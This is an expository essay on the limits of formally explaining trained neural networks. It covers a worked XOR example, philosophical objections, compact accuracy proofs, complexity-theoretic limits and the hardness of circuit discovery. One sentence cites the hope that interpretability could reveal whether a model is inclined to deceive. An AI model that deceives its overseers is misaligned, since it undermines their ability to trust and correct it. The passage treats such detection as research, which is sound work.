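# Formal explanation and situated meaning in machine learning

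## What it would mean to explain a trained model completely

Machine learning programs get their behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. The best known, such as chatbots and image generators, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numbers an automatic procedure has repeatedly adjusted until the outputs came out right. A network's owner can print every one of those numbers and still be unable to say why it answers one question well and a similar one badly. Some researchers hope to solve this problem with a formal account, either a program or a proof, of everything the network does. Scholars of human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) and of the philosophy of technology respond that meaning arises when people build, question and use a system, so a description of its insides cannot contain that meaning.

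### Networks, weights and training

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, is a small calculation. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a number called the bias, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which neurons further along use as an input. Engineers choose the number of neurons and how they connect, and training sets the weights and biases.

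In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) followed the training of a very small network with two inputs, two middle neurons and one output neuron. It had nine weights and biases in total. The task was "exclusive or" (XOR), where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They started from small random values, ran inputs through the network and measured the loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs and the right answers. They then used backpropagation to calculate which way to change each of the nine numbers to lower the loss, and changed each one slightly. Nobody decided what either middle neuron was for. In one run, the loss stayed around 0.25 for about 70,000 rounds, which is the loss of a network that answers 0.5 to every input, and then dropped towards zero.

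Large models are made in the same way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A character in a video game speaks a line because a person programmed it to, but inside a modern model, he reports, its makers find matrices of billions of numbers that somehow perform the model's tasks.

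In one sense, every trained model already has a complete formal description: its weights and the code that runs them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out how little this helps. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and its makers can inspect every weight and operation after training, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how such a network told a cat from a dog. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the point more precisely. For any input, one can write out all the multiplications and additions that lead to the output. The resulting trace is a correct and complete formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but it does not help anyone understand the network.

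So researchers who want a formal account must want more than formality and completeness. The more ambitious of them want a full formal explanation, which is a description in mathematics or code that accounts for all of a model's behaviour, is faithful (it matches how the model computes its output, and is not merely plausible), and is simpler than the model's list of weights.

### A network small enough to read

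*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review that works through XOR by hand, gives a set of weights that does the job exactly. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two inputs, h₁ and h₂ for the activations of the two middle neurons, and y for the output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The "max" is ReLU. All four weights into the middle neurons are 1, their biases are 0 and −1, the weights into the output are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. The sums for the four inputs that matter are as follows.

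| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

That describes the network only as arithmetic. In words, the network computes "one or the other, but not both". Anyone who hears this phrase can fill in the last column without doing any arithmetic, which is much of what people want from an explanation.

*On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) formally expresses "one or the other, but not both" as two simpler tests joined together: at least one input is on, and not both are. The network instead counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. When both are on, h₁ outputs 2, so the final sum is 0. If h₁ only tested whether at least one input was on, it would output 1, and the sum would be 1 − 2 = −1 instead of the correct 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness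 if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. "One or the other, but not both" has behavioural faithfulness but lacks explanatory faithfulness, because it gives the right outputs through different steps.

It might pass on both for a different network. Yang and colleagues list the weights of several trained networks that use a smoother function in place of ReLU. In one, a middle neuron is active only when neither input is on, and the other is active unless both are on. The output neuron counts the "neither" signal against the answer, so this network does combine "at least one" with "not both". In another, one middle neuron responds when only the first input is on, and the other responds when only the second is. The outputs of the two networks agree to within a few hundredths. Even within a single network trained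 on XOR, the steps may be open to several interpretations, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) documents at length.

The phrase "all of a model's behaviour" also needs care, because the description "one or the other" doesn't cover every input. Given the numbers 3 and 0, for example, the hand-built network returns −1. A description that covers every input is easy to find, because the output depends only on the sum of the two inputs. The output is 0 when the sum is zero or less, rises with the sum to a peak of 1 when the sum is 1, and then falls by one for each further unit, becoming negative once the sum passes 2. This description is faithful, complete and shorter than the nine numbers with their wiring, so the toy network has a full formal explanation. For larger models, researchers usually settle for less. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation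 is always relative to a particular behaviour and range of examples.

Simplicity is the requirement that the weights themselves fail, and it is hard to define. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate it with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, although a player who follows three rules will never lose. Shortness is not enough, however, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but no easier to understand.

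### Two research programmes

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the internal steps by which a trained network produces its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. In the toy network, one might guess that h₂ detects when both inputs are on, then hold h₂ at zero and run the four inputs again. Three outputs stay the same and the fourth changes from 0 to 2, as the guess predicts. In large models, researchers usually study features (patterns of activity that they treat as standing for one concept) and circuits (subsets of components and connections that carry out one task). *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says the field "promises to fully uncover the computations of neural networks", and Amodei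 looks forward to a kind of MRI scan that would show whether a model is inclined to deceive. But Barez and colleagues count the pursuit of complete understanding as only one of six research orientations, alongside a pragmatic one that aims only for whatever helps with a given safety task.

Explainable AI is the wider field of methods for making model outputs understandable to people, and many of its methods never look inside the model. According to Sharkey and colleagues, much of this work asks why a model made one particular decision, whereas mechanistic interpretability asks how it solves a whole class of problems. Some methods mark the regions of a photograph that weighed most in a classification. Others alter the input and record how the output changes. Given the toy network and the input (1, 0), such a method would flip each input in turn and report that both mattered, because either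 flip changes the answer from 1 to 0. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes, and then criticises, the hope behind such reports, which is that people who see a model's relevant reasons can better decide when to trust, contest or overrule it.

### Three objections of rising strength

Critics who say that explanation is situated, meaning that it depends on the particular people, tools, place and moment, may be making any of three claims. We can tell these apart using just the toy network. Suppose it controls a staircase lamp, and its two inputs are switches at the bottom and top of the stairs.

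Purpose-dependence is the claim that whether an explanation is good depends on who is asking, what they ask, and why. A visitor who wonders why the lamp is on needs to hear that the switches are set differently. An electrician with a worn switch that sends 0.5 instead of 1 needs the account of the rising and falling sum. An engineer who plans to change the weight of −2 wants to know what the subtraction is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend mechanistic interpretability, accept that the ideal level of detail depends on the interpreter's goals, since an explanation good enough for crude interventions may be far too coarse for a guarantee.

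Purpose-dependence is compatible with full formal explanation. All three answers are true of the same nine numbers, and a person with the full account could derive each of them. Purpose-dependence implies only that no single way of presenting the account is best for everybody.

Interpreter-dependence is the claim that what a part of a network is said to mean depends on the concepts and tools of those who interpret it. A logician will call h₂ the "both" neuron. Someone who thinks in binary arithmetic, where one plus one is written 10, will see a machine for adding two digits, in which h₁ is the total, h₂ is the carry, and the output, total minus twice the carry, is the last digit of the sum. Both readings fit every row of the table and every intermediate step equally well, so the nine numbers give no reason to prefer "both" to "carry". Pafla and colleagues warn that researchers studying language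 models may therefore supply their own categories and then mistake them for the model's concepts.

How much this complicates a full formal explanation depends on whether the names are part of it. The formula for y stays the same whatever anyone calls h₂, but explaining what h₂ stands for requires vocabulary from outside the formula. Formal work has begun to account for this. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the length of an explanation into an objective part, which describes the structure, and a subjective part, which relates that structure to what an interpreter already understands.

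Constitution by use is the stronger claim that the meaning to be explained does not exist before people engage with the system. *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) draws on the philosopher of physics Karen Barad to reject the assumption that the thing to be explained is already inside the model. It argues that interpretations emerge from the encounter of model, people, tools and circumstances. Pafla and colleagues reach a similar position through the computer scientist Paul Dourish, who, like Ludwig Wittgenstein and Lucy Suchman, looks for meaning in what people do.

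Constitution by use starts from the fact that, in the toy network, 1 means "on" or "true" only by convention. If people let 0 stand for "true" and 1 for "false" throughout, the same nine numbers compute "both or neither". A defender of formal explanation can reply that the convention can be added to the explanation, and everything then follows as before. But constitution by use holds that users do more than label something already there, and that until people wire the network to a lamp or rely on it in some other way, there is only arithmetic and no "exclusive or" to explain.

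It is not obvious whether a full formal explanation is possible if use constitutes meaning. If the arithmetic is what needs explaining, the formula for y explains it, and the claim about use concerns a different subject. If the meaning of the outputs is what needs explaining, a description of the network alone would leave it out, and the formalist would have to describe the use as well. Much of the dispute is about whether a formal explanation can do that.

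The three claims often appear together, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a survey found that doctors and programmers asked for different explanations of the same model, that would support purpose-dependence, but it wouldn't settle whether the model contained anything definite to explain. Similarly, a proof about a small network doesn't show that every user needs the same explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi show that the claims need not be held together. They hold that explanations depend on the interpreter's purposes and concepts, but also that a trained network that generalises well contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can approach more or less closely. Morreale and colleagues deny that any such explanation exists before someone interprets the network.

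## Proving what a small network does

The four-row table for the XOR network proves that its accuracy on the inputs that matter is 100%. But the table doubles with each added switch, so for most networks it would be far too long to compute. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to replace most of the rows with an explanation of how the network works. They reasoned that a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, so the quality of the proof can measure the quality of the explanation.

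### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to read K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. In the main experiment, K was 4. Each network has 8,320 weights and a single attention head, which gives every number in the sequence a score, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and averages the numbers' contributions in proportion to those shares. The network uses this average to score each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

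The weights make the head attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever gets the attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 30, nearly all the attention goes to 50, which the head copies to the output. The sequence 49, 50, 49, 49 is harder, because 50 gets only about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the rest. The last number also reaches the output by a route that bypasses the head, but this route and the order of the numbers have negligible effects.

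So far, the work is ordinary mechanistic interpretability. It doesn't rule out that several negligible effects could combine to give a wrong answer for some of the millions of possible sequences. The account also has a known gap, since the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

A verifier is a program that turns an explanation into a guarantee. Let θ stand for a network's weights and α(θ) for its true accuracy, which is the share of all possible sequences that it answers correctly. The verifier V takes the weights and an explanation π, and returns a number b:

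b = V(θ, π) ≤ α(θ)

The notation here follows Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*; Gross and colleagues had built the explanation into the program. The inequality must hold for all weights and all explanations, including false ones, so a false explanation can make b too low but never too high. Without this requirement, as Wu and colleagues point out, an explanation could contain a high accuracy figure and the verifier would return it. A program that always returns 0 also satisfies the inequality. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning true but useless.

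A complete proof combines a mathematical argument, written by people, that V satisfies the inequality for every network of the given design with a computer's record of each step of running V on one particular set of weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by T, the number of arithmetic operations needed to run V. They also describe how a fully rigorous version must bound rounding errors, since computers do not calculate with exact real numbers. The tightness of the bound is b/α(θ), which equals 1 when the guaranteed accuracy b matches the true accuracy α(θ). A good explanation should give a tight bound using few operations.

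### Checking 16,777,216 sequences, or far fewer

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The brute-force verifier runs the network on every sequence and returns the exact accuracy, without using the explanation. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

The cubic proof of Gross and colleagues takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, which is about four million times fewer. It uses the fact that an attention head averages its inputs. In the example 12, 50, 7, 30, suppose the network answers 50 when both places besides those of 50 and 30 hold 12, and also when both hold 7. It must then answer 50 when they hold one of each, because the mixture cannot favour a wrong answer more than the worse of the two unmixed cases does. The verifier therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different values (the largest number, the last number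 and one filler). There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of these values, and for each one the verifier checks the possible numbers of fillers, assuming the least favourable order. On average, this guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%.

Even shorter proofs do not check each combination of three values. Since the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, a verifier can group all sufficiently small fillers and assume the worst case for the group. It can also replace the full table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which larger numbers score higher, plus an allowance for error.

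| Proof for K = 4 | What it uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Only the network's outputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separate routes through the network; averaging by the head | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The above, with small fillers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank | The above, with simplified attention scores and direct route | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
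| Quadratic | The above, simplified further | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof saves more computation as K grows. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

### What a shorter proof gives up

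Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and ran them on the 151 networks, then checked the approach on another 604 networks with K set to 5, 10 or 20. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. They also left less of the network unexplained, as measured by the number of free parameters that a proof still has to check by enumeration. This number falls from about a billion for brute force to about 16,000 for the cubic proof, and to between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones.

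In these results, the proofs that use the most understanding give the worst guarantees, because the understanding is used to shorten the proof, and a shorter description usually loses something. Among proofs of similar length, those that use more understanding give better guarantees. The verifiers that treat attention scores as one simple pattern gave tighter bounds on networks where that pattern was more dominant, although its dominance accounted for only about 41% of the variation in tightness even for the strategy with the clearest trend. The bound therefore reflects, at least roughly, how faithful an explanation is.

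This makes compact proofs an attractive way to grade explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared them with three other interpretability methods on criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and accuracy, and judged them promising because they account for many of these criteria. A verifier also offers some protection against unfaithful explanations, since a plausible explanation that doesn't fit the weights will not produce a high bound.

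### Small errors with no structure

The proofs stop giving useful guarantees when they have to account for many small errors with no known pattern. In the largest-of-K networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices (tables of numbers) together. One pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so keeping only this pattern causes little error, but computing the product takes a lot of computation. The proof would be shorter if each matrix were simplified before multiplying. However, each simplification introduces a small error, and the proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee trivial.

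Suppose a network adds up 100 numbers and an explanation gets each one wrong by 0.01, either too high or too low. The total error will typically be around 0.1 if the signs are random, but 1 if they are all the same. With random signs, a network whose right answer leads by 0.5 would almost certainly be correct. But a verifier given only the size of the errors couldn't certify it, because it must allow for a total error of 1. It could add up the actual errors, but that means redoing the work the explanation was supposed to save.

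Better tools may not solve this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a human could understand for why errors don't build up across a network's layers. In his slides, *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross notes that most existing work glosses over small noise, and asks whether anyone wants an explanation of it. Someone trying to understand how the network finds the largest number probably doesn't, but a worst-case proof has to account for the noise.

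### How far the method has reached

The original networks had no neurons of the kind in the XOR example, and neurons are harder to summarise because ReLU treats positive and negative totals differently. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that adds two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 58 plus 3 is 2. Earlier researchers had described what went into and came out of the layer of neurons, but not how it worked. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate the area. For the network they studied most closely, the approximation's actual error was 3–5%, depending on the component. Without running the network on all its inputs, they could prove only that the error was at most 48–70%. They knew that surpluses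 of rectangles in some places partly cancel shortages in others, but not how to calculate the effect with little computation. Their guarantee covers only the layer of neurons, not the accuracy of the whole network.

Wu and colleagues obtained guarantees for whole networks. They trained 100 networks, each with one layer of ReLU neurons, to combine permutations of five objects, which means finding the single reordering that has the same effect as two reorderings in turn. The 120 possible permutations give 14,400 input pairs. The verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the next highest in the idealised network, and bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Whenever this lead is larger than the bound, the real network must be right. The idealised network is symmetrical,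 so the lead is the same for every pair and one run is enough to find it.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. When Wu and colleagues inspected these, they found that many did not work as the explanation described, which they had not noticed before the proofs failed. Some lacked neurons that the explanation required.

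Wu and colleagues also built a verifier from an explanation other researchers had published for the same kind of network, and it returned a bound of 0% every time. They do not conclude that the older explanation is simply false, since it includes correct observations and their translation of it into a verifier may have been too pessimistic. A low bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high bound is strong evidence for one.

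All these proofs depended on people writing a new verifier for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general recipe instead. It starts from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train to redescribe the activity of many layers at once as a combination of features. The proof then follows the error from layer to layer. If ε is the largest possible gap between the real activity and the redescription, then

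εₗ ≤ sₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

where sₗ is the most that layer l can stretch a difference and δₗ is the new error that arises there. If four layers in a row could each triple a difference, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.81 before counting any new errors. A large part of δ comes from features that interact inside the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, while the redescription became about 20% less accurate.

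The recipe's test case was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters (its weights and biases) that writes simple English stories. The bound for the whole model was vacuous, but the bounds within a single layer of neurons were not. This appears to be the largest model for which the method has given any useful guarantee. In work from 2025 and 2026, the most complex networks with a useful guarantee on overall accuracy seem to be Wu and colleagues' permutation networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports that accuracy proofs still work only on small models, and that the same is true of methods for finding circuits that provably agree with the full network over a region of inputs.

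Researchers can study larger models if they accept weaker guarantees. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about a transformer's attention, such as which tokens receive the most, but only for inputs within a set distance of one example. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies how six language models complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". It certifies that a small set of attention heads is enough to reach a given accuracy, but these certificates are statistical findings rather than proofs, because they rest on experiments with an error rate set at 5%.

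The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original compact-proofs work, drops the requirement of a worst-case guarantee in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks. The goal is to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without testing it on sample inputs. The estimate may be too high or too low, so it does not have to assume that random noise does as much harm as possible. For a 10-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, ARC's reasoning gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters. ARC can describe what several neurons do in a 432-parameter network, but does not yet understand the whole network.

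Gross and colleagues had a guarantee for a network with 8,320 parameters, while 432 are too many for ARC, because the two groups set different standards. ARC wants an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. A guarantee of 95% for a network that is right 99.92% of the time would fall well short of this, because a test on 10,000 random sequences would give a much closer figure, though not certainty. In August, Hilton (2026) still described ARC's standard as surprisingly difficult to meet in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does better than sampling, but for untrained networks with random weights.

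ARC doesn't expect people to read the explanations it is looking for. According to its *Competing with sampling*, an explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. That would drop the requirement that a full formal explanation be simpler than the weights.

### What someone has to choose first

Each of these guarantees depends on choices that the proof doesn't justify. Gross and colleagues chose the task of finding the largest number, treated all sequences as equally likely, and measured success by the share of right answers. Different choices would have led to different theorems about the same weights.

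The usefulness of a guarantee can depend heavily on which inputs it covers. Only 2,401 of the 16,777,216 sequences consist entirely of numbers below 7, where the copying is unreliable. A network could get all of these wrong and still be more than 99.98% accurate, so a guarantee of 95% over all sequences, though true, would be worthless to someone whose numbers are always that small.

ARC defines an explanation of a model as an estimate of its loss, so the measure of success is part of the definition. *Interactions between crosscoder features* takes good understanding to mean being able to prove a low loss on the training data. For a language model, that loss reflects how well it predicts text, not whether its answers are true.

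Computer scientists knew this problem long before neural networks became common. In a blog post on Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of programs that come with proofs, egdaylight recounts that Dijkstra distinguished turning an informal problem into a formal specification from turning that specification into a program. He called the first step the "Pleasantness Problem" and took the second more seriously. Compact proofs belong to the second step, since they can show that a network meets a specification but not that the specification captures what anyone wanted. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, introduces the method as a test of whether interpretability helps to prove things "we care about knowing", but does not specify who "we" are.

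The formalist can accept all this. People choose the task, the inputs and the measure of success, but once these are fixed, b ≤ α(θ) holds for everybody, including people who would have chosen differently. Anyone who doubts it can check the argument and rerun the verifier. A person with different needs can ask for a different theorem. Gross and colleagues show that their method carries over to other input distributions and, with a little more work, to another measure of success. The person with small numbers could therefore have a guarantee about small numbers, though it would probably be a poor one. On this view, the choice of a specification is just a case of purpose-dependence.

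This reply is strongest when everyone agrees on the specification, as with "the largest number". Gross and colleagues say their template covers any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". People have not agreed on a specification for honest or helpful answers, and until they do, a verifier cannot check for either quality.

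## How much simpler than the model an explanation can be

In the experiments on finding the largest number, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Some of that loss came from the particular verifiers, and better ones might recover it. Some may be unavoidable, because a description can be shortened only so far before it describes something else. Rao (2025) set out to find that limit in *The Limits of AI Explainability*.

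### The shortest program

Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. A table of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can output zero for every input, while a table of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

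The length depends on the programming language. But a program written for one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so the two lengths never differ by more than the fixed length of an interpreter. That difference is negligible for a model with billions of weights. It can matter a lot for an explanation of a few lines, because "exclusive or" is a short description only in a language that already has the term.

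Rao compares only the outputs of f and g, so the theory concerns what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. An explanation that must also match the model's intermediate steps cannot be shorter than K(f) and may have to be much longer.

### Why a shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao's complexity gap theorem says that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program has only K(g) bits, and by definition no program shorter than K(f) computes f.

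The theorem follows almost directly from the definition and doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, which can be a tiny share. For example, "it returns the largest number" is wrong about an average largest-number network on only about 13,400 of the 16,777,216 sequences. Many people would prefer that short explanation to an exact one, which would have to reproduce the network's mistakes and might have to list them if they follow no pattern.

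Rao also states a trade-off between error and complexity. Let εf(k) be the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve, where the error is the largest distance d between the two outputs on any input. For every k below K(f) − c,

εf(k) ≥ the smallest d(f(x), y) over all inputs x and all outputs y ≠ f(x)

The error is at least as large as the smallest possible mistake. This bound is 1 for a model that outputs whole numbers, but zero for a model that can output any real number, because mistakes can then be arbitrarily small. The bound is also the same whether an explanation is a tenth as long as the shortest program or nearly as long, so it does not measure how accuracy changes with length.

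### Functions with no pattern

Counting programs gives a stronger result for random functions. Ten yes/no inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If a coin toss decides the yes/no answer for each combination, the full table of answers takes 1,024 bits, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs have at most 1,013 bits, and each computes at most one table. So fewer than one table in 1,000 can be computed by a program at least 11 bits shorter than the table itself.

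A random table almost certainly has no very short explanation, even if the explanation may be wrong on up to a quarter of the inputs. Any given program will agree with the table on about half of the inputs, and the chance that it agrees on at least three quarters is no more than e⁻¹²⁸. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, so the chance that at least one of them does this well is below 1 in 10²⁵.

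The error for a random function falls gradually as the explanation grows. Rao goes too far in concluding that it stays at a quarter or more for programs almost as long as the table. The number of programs doubles with each extra bit, and beyond about 180 bits there are too many for Rao's argument to work. Also, a program that stores 922 of the 1,024 answers and outputs "no" for the other 102 will get about half of those right, for an error of about 5%.

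Trained networks are far from random in this sense. A largest-number network has 8,320 weights, which take about 266,000 bits at 32 bits each. A table of its answers to every sequence would take about 100 million bits. Almost no random function has a description hundreds of times shorter than its table. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave like random functions for some inputs, but whether any do is an empirical question.

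A large number of inputs is a separate obstacle to a simple explanation. For functions whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, Rao describes an explanation that cuts the range of each input into equal parts and records one output for each cell. With ten parts per input, two inputs need 100 records and ten inputs need ten billion. This method gives an upper bound on the length needed, since a shorter explanation may also work. Rao also offers a lower bound, but it cannot hold for every such function, because a function that always returns 7 obeys the rate limit with any number of inputs and has a very short program.

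Explanations that cover only some inputs can be much shorter, as Rao also argues. For instance, when the XOR network's two inputs add up to between 0 and 1, its output is their sum.

### How much room the theorem leaves

The gap theorem compares an explanation with the shortest program for the model, which may be far shorter than the list of weights. Suppose an engineer trains a network with a billion weights on the four rows of the XOR table. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, a short training script and its random seed will reproduce every weight. K(f), the length of the shortest program, therefore can't be much more than the length of that script, however large the network is. The script would be a poor explanation, because a reader would learn nothing from it about how the finished network works.

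So Rao's claim that nothing simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly is true only if "the model itself" means its shortest program. A full formal explanation only has to be simpler than the weights, which is a much easier requirement. Rao also proves that a function with a program of C bits has an exact explanation of C bits. The XOR network already has such an explanation, which is that its output rises and then falls as the sum increases.

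It is unclear how compressible large trained networks are. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, quote a survey's remark that engineers can often remove much of a network with little or no loss in performance. This suggests a lot of redundancy, but a pruned network with almost the same score may still answer many individual inputs differently, so pruning is weak evidence of how short a program for the original function could be.

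There is also no general way to calculate K(f), because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose a program could return the complexity of any function. A short program could then use it to go through all finite tables in order, stop at the first with a complexity above a billion bits, and compute that table. But a table computed by a short program has low complexity, which is a contradiction. A researcher who found a short program for a network would prove that K(f) is at most that program's length, but would learn much less from a failed search, since a short program may still exist.

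This weakens Rao's lesson for regulators that no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The claim is reasonable if "unrestricted" includes models that have no short approximation, but a regulator can't use it to tell whether a particular model is one of them.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, someone has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed for this search grows with the size of the network. They worked with networks made only of layers of neurons, like the XOR network. Transformers also contain such layers.

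A sufficient circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, with the connections between them, that gives the same output as the whole network when run alone. In the XOR network, the circuit for the input (1, 0) needs only the middle neuron h₁, but a circuit that works for all four inputs needs both middle neurons.

A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, far too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard. A method that always solved this problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the network's size, would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems for which researchers have found none in decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

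Adolfi and colleagues base one of their proofs on the problem of deciding whether a group contains k people who all know each other. For any group, they construct a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when k such people exist. For k = 3, the circuit has eight neurons, with three for the people, three for the pairs and the two extras. Anyone who could find small circuits quickly could therefore solve this NP-hard problem quickly.

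Their results for other tasks are mixed.

| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | Hard | Harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of neurons whose activations, copied from one input, carry its output over to others | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard | Hard |
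| Check that removing a few neurons from a chosen set never changes the output | Hard, but tractable if the set is small | Hard, but tractable if the set and the number of input neurons are small |
| Find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Tractable | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one list of examples and not to another | Tractable | Open |

A circuit that is sufficient for every input is harder to find because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out any input on which it disagrees with the model. Compact proofs are meant to shorten this kind of check. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Accepting a circuit that is nearly the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty either, because no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

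The tractable search finds a sufficient circuit that need not be the smallest. One can switch neurons off in turn until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. That neuron is essential to the remaining circuit, although others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method, published by Conmy and others in 2023, also removes components one at a time. It is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find the smallest ones. In their view, this helps explain why reported circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail outside the examples used to find them. For example, the circuit with h₁ alone would pass a test on three rows of the XOR table but fail on the fourth.

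### What hardness implies for trained networks

These theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, whether people, machines or both carry it out, but they leave open a fast method for the networks that training produces. The networks in the proofs encode puzzles about acquaintances, and training may never produce anything like them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they say the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often give conflicting results or return unfaithful circuits. That evidence is hard to interpret, because a poor method would fail in the same ways even if the problem were easy. Their 2024 paper calls basic circuit-finding infeasible, but the proofs don't show this for trained networks.

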